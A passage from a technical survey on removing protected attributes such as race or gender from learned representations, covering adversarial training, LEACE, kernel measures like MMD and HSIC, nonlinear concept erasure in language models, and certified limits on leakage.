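The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained and tested on the same tweets. The adversary had therefore missed information that a predictor of its own class could use. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the probe for race in the sentiment task did even better, at 59.7%.

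Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped in some cases, but none removed the attribute. Five adversaries lowered probe accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. When they correlated race with sentiment, so that one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, larger adversaries increased the leakage. Rare words may partly explain why the attribute remained. The tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which perhaps appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

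### An automated search for the attribute

A probe may fail only because it was a poor choice. To make this less likely, Cerrato and colleagues used software that automatically searches over preprocessing steps, model types and settings. They applied it to eight methods on six datasets: COMPAS, the 1994 census data, bank marketing, German credit, and newer census data from Alaska and from Hawaii. They chose those two states because the software predicted race from the raw data much better than linear models did, which suggested a complicated relationship that would be hard to remove.

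For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits of the data. On each split they tuned the method only to predict Y, then retrained it at 11 penalty weights γ from 0 to 1. They took the outputs of the second-to-last layer as Z, had the software learn to predict S from Z, and scored its predictions on held-out people. They fitted about 225,000 models, and the automated searches fitted about 110,000 more.

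Most of the methods performed about equally well when judged by their decisions, and higher penalties gave fairer decisions. The representations differed much more. At high penalties, the software's predictions of S approached chance for the four methods with random or quantised encoders: the layer of random binary neurons, a version of it that rounds instead of drawing at random, Louizos and colleagues' variational fair autoencoder, and Moyer and colleagues' method. Its predictions stayed well above chance at many or all penalties for the other four: an adversarial classifier, Deep Domain Confusion, an invertible network that gathers S into one entry and then deletes it, and Zemel and colleagues' method. The test of Zemel and colleagues' method used a software library's deterministic version, although the original design seems to have been random.

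This fits the impossibility theorem for deterministic encoders. The rounding version did well without randomness, so a small number of possible outputs may matter as much as noise. Predicting S for new people shows that the information is there, but a failed prediction is weaker evidence because a different predictor might still succeed. As γ approaches 1, the loss also gives almost no weight to predicting Y, so some representations may have passed because they contained very little information about anything.

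The adversarial classifier made fair decisions on COMPAS, although its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are related, a weak classifier will look fair. At the toy lender, suppose Z is the whole form and a vendor's decisions match Y with probability a, regardless of S. The parity gap is then 0.4 (2a − 1). A perfect classifier has a gap of 40 points and one that is right 60% of the time has a gap of 8 points, but Z leaks one bit about S in both cases. A later vendor with a more accurate classifier could therefore produce a larger gap from the same Z.

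### Erasure against linear predictors

Since no test covers every predictor, some researchers choose a small class V and enforce I_V = 0 exactly. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) did this for linear predictors in *LEACE*, where X is an existing model's representation and Z is an edited version of it. They prove that no linear predictor of S can do better than a constant, under any convex loss, if and only if the average of Z is the same in every group. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between every entry of Z and S.

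If the representation has the same average in every group, so does the output of any linear predictor. Under a convex loss, such as the logarithmic loss, a predictor's average loss within each group is at least the loss at its average output, so always predicting that average does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, changing a constant predictor by a small linear term in the direction of the difference lowers the logarithmic loss.

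LEACE is the edit that achieves this while changing X as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

Z = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X]).

W rescales X to make its entries uncorrelated with equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with S, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. When S is binary, the method removes a single direction. It needs no training loop, and unlike most of the methods so far, it meets its criterion exactly, at least on the data used to compute it.

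If X is normally distributed in each group, with the same covariances, equal averages imply independence. Otherwise, a lot of information about S can remain. Suppose Z is a single number, normally distributed with an average of 0 in each of two equally large groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. LEACE does not change Z, because the averages are already equal. A predictor that uses the absolute value of Z can still guess S correctly 74% of the time.

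The criterion doesn't even limit the parity gap of a linear score with a cut-off. Suppose Z is always 0 for S = 1, while for S = 0 it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Z averages 0 in both groups, but a vendor who approves everyone above −0.5 accepts everyone with S = 1 and only 10% of those with S = 0. Belrose and colleagues' claim that linear classifiers satisfy statistical parity under this criterion therefore holds for average scores, not for approval rates.

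Later layers of a network can also convert information that linear predictors can't use into a form that they can. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer of a language model in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

### Leakage among people with the same target

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies LEACE on medical images, where hospitals may share representations instead of scans. In the main case, Y is whether a patient has a collapsed lung and S is whether the X-ray shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

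When Y and S are related, a representation Z can't have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same Y, unless it gives up its linear signal about Y. Suppose the average of Z is m₁ for everyone with Y = 1 and m₀ for everyone with Y = 0, whatever their S. The overall averages of the two groups defined by S then differ by Δ(m₁ − m₀), where Δ is the difference in their rates of Y = 1. If this difference in averages is zero and Δ isn't, then m₁ = m₀, so Z has no linear signal about Y. This result is the linear version of the conflict between independence and equalized odds.

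LEACE equalises the overall averages, so what remains can show up among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues found this on the X-rays, and also with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. On the X-rays, an attacker who had the edited representations and knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube. An attacker with only the representations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, so an auditor who ran only that attack might have concluded that there was nothing left to find. The toy lender's three-value encoder has the same weakness in an extreme form, because a vendor who sees the middle value and learns that the applicant repaid knows that S = 1.

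They also warn that it is circular to test LEACE with a linear probe trained on the same data used to fit it. The probe outputs a constant, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. This result follows from the formula and is not evidence about new patients.

The paper's variant instead removes the differences in averages within each diagnosis. With it, linear models regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about the same. But it doesn't remove the information about S that can be inferred from the diagnosis itself.

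### Kernel measures

A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two representations are. A common choice is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2w²), which is close to 1 when z and z′ are much closer together than the width w, and close to 0 when they are much farther apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarity within the two groups with similarity between them:

MMD² = (average k within S = 0) + (average k within S = 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

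A kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features of z, and MMD is the distance between the two groups' averages of these features. If the only features are the entries of z, MMD is zero whenever LEACE's condition holds. The kernel above is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups and is therefore independent of group membership.

The variational fair autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both have MMD in their losses, but the autoencoder also adds noise. The automated search could barely predict S from the autoencoder's representations at high penalties, but predicted it well from Deep Domain Confusion's, so the choice of measure didn't determine the outcome.

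The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, extends the idea to attributes of any kind. It uses one kernel for Z and another for S, and adds up the squared covariances between the features of the one and the features of the other. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, estimate it from n people as

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH)/n²,

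where K and L hold the similarities of all pairs in Z and in S, and H subtracts averages. With characteristic kernels it too is zero only under independence. For a yes-or-no S, if L is 1 for pairs in the same group and 0 for other pairs, HSIC equals 2π²(1 − π)² MMD², where π is the share of people with S = 1. The factor is 0.125 for equal groups but only 0.0002 when one group makes up 1% of people. A penalty on HSIC therefore largely ignores small groups, even more than one on mutual information.

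These measures establish independence only when they are exactly zero, and they can be small even when the representation reveals S completely. The table compares three representations that each determine S. The last consists of nine coin flips and the XOR of S with all nine.

| | Z is −1, 0 or 1, and S = 1 when Z = 0 | N and S XOR N | Ten entries whose XOR is S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.918 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
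| Difference between group averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², with w = 1 | 0.355 | 0.155 | 0.0000003 |
| HSIC | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.00000004 |

In a sample of n people, chance alone produces an MMD² of order 1/n, so we could not detect the dependence in the last column in a dataset of ordinary size.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. Dividing the first representation by 10 lowers its MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007, although a vendor can still separate the groups perfectly. An encoder can rescale its own output this way if the width w stays fixed. MMD limits how far the groups' averages can differ for any smooth score, but a yes-or-no cut-off isn't smooth, so MMD doesn't limit the parity gap in general. Akbari and colleagues openly assume that any real dependence is smooth, because with unrestricted functions one could find an apparent dependence in any finite sample.

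Tang and colleagues, who include HSIC among their penalties, likewise accept that exact independence is hard to verify.

### One-dimensional projections

Comparing distributions is much easier for single numbers than for long vectors. One can therefore choose a direction a, compute the weighted sum a·Z for each person, and require this sum to have the same distribution in both groups. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that if this holds for every direction, Z itself has the same distribution in both groups and is therefore independent of S. LEACE equalises only the average of each weighted sum, so it guarantees less.

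In practice a program can check only some directions. With N and S XOR N, each entry alone is independent of S, but their sum reveals S, because it is 1 when S = 1 and either 0 or 2 when S = 0. With 511 coin flips and an entry that completes the XOR, the sum of all the entries still reveals S, since it is even for one group and odd for the other. But a program that draws directions at random is very unlikely to draw one close to the direction of this sum. Along a typical direction, both groups follow what looks like the same bell curve, and no sample of realistic size would distinguish them.

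### Erasing concepts from language models

Most recent tests of erasure use two sources of text. One is a set of short biographies, with 28 professions as Y and gender as S. The other is tweets, with sentiment or mentions as Y and dialect as a stand-in for race. Researchers edit representations from a language model before use.

Early nonlinear methods mapped X to kernel features and erased S linearly there. Akbari and colleagues note that this protects only against predictors that are linear in those features. They tested several earlier methods with nonlinear probes, and even with the best methods, the probes' accuracy was 8 to 14 points above that of always guessing the larger group. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders to lower HSIC with S, and realigns the features between rounds to preserve the information needed for the task. It reduced the probes' accuracy to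 about the level of guessing.

Erasing gender from the representations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with profession labels available during erasure, reduced accuracy on professions only mildly. The reduction was larger with the older BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that such trade-offs partly reflect how a model arranges what it has learned, rather than an unavoidable link between gender and profession.

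In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead project X onto fewer dimensions while matching the groups' distributions. Probe accuracy fell to near chance in some settings, but the attribute became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to the privacy funnel with zero leakage. They penalise HSIC and train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and S together. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is exactly independent of S, Z keeps as much information about X as any independent deterministic representation can. On BERT representations of biographies, probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, against 53.7% for guessing, and profession with 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at similar gender accuracy.

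They then tried other kinds of probe, with these accuracies for S.

| | Biographies, gender | Mention, race | Sentiment, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention data, nearest neighbours predicted race clearly better than the network did. The network's result corresponds to a parity gap of about 6 points, but the nearest-neighbour result shows that a vendor could create a gap of about 15 points.

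They also tested for independence without training a predictor. The test computes HSIC between Z and S, shuffles S 500 times, and rejects independence if the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If Z were independent of S, about one test in 20 would reject by chance. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of 20 tests rejected independence on either tweet dataset. With 5,000, 13 of 20 did on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. So the representations were never independent, and the smaller samples were too small to show it. The published leakage figures may also be a little optimistic, because they report the best of five training runs for every method.

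Some edits hide the attribute without removing it. Simai and colleagues tested several edits that push a language model's internal states away from toxic text. One, which matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states, lowered the accuracy of new toxicity probes from 86.8% to 71.3%. But anyone who knows the edit's formula can undo it, and when Simai and colleagues did so, accuracy rose back to 84.9%.

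### Certificates that hold for every predictor

Some encoders allow a guarantee against all predictors, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Suppose Z has only k possible values, so that it sorts people into k cells, and a vendor learns nothing except the cell. A decision rule is then a choice of which cells to approve, and there are only 2^k of them. As before, the largest parity gap that any vendor can create is

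½ Σ |p(z|S=1) − p(z|S=0)|,

and the lender can estimate it by counting n people from each group who played no part in training the encoder. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to all 2^k choices at once shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the true value exceeds the counted one by at most

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n).

The table gives this margin at 95% confidence.

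| Cells | 5,000 people per group | 500,000 people per group | Most that Z can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 points | 0.4 points | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 12.0 points | 1.2 points | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 37.3 points | 3.7 points | 10.0 bits |

With two groups of equal size, the leakage in bits is at most the largest gap written as a fraction, so certifying that the gap is at most 5 percentage points also certifies that the leakage is at most 0.05 bits.

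FARE, a method that Jovanović and colleagues published in 2023, provides certificates of this kind. Cerrato and colleagues mention it as a way around the impossibility theorem, but it wasn't among the eight methods they tested. Its drawback is a coarse representation, in which all applicants in the same cell look identical to the vendor. A lender that wants finer cells needs far more data to certify them. The certificate also no longer holds if the population changes, and it doesn't cover a vendor that has other data about the applicants.

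Adding noise can guarantee a limit on every vendor's gap without any counting. Suppose an encoder limits the length of its output vector to C and then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of t × C to every entry. No vendor's gap can then exceed 2Φ(1/t) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whatever the encoder has learned. This doesn't cover Tang and colleagues' method, which leaves one of its two vectors free of noise. A tight limit also requires a lot of noise. At t = 1 the limit is 68 points, and lowering it to 1 point requires t to be about 80, which would leave very little information for a vendor to use.
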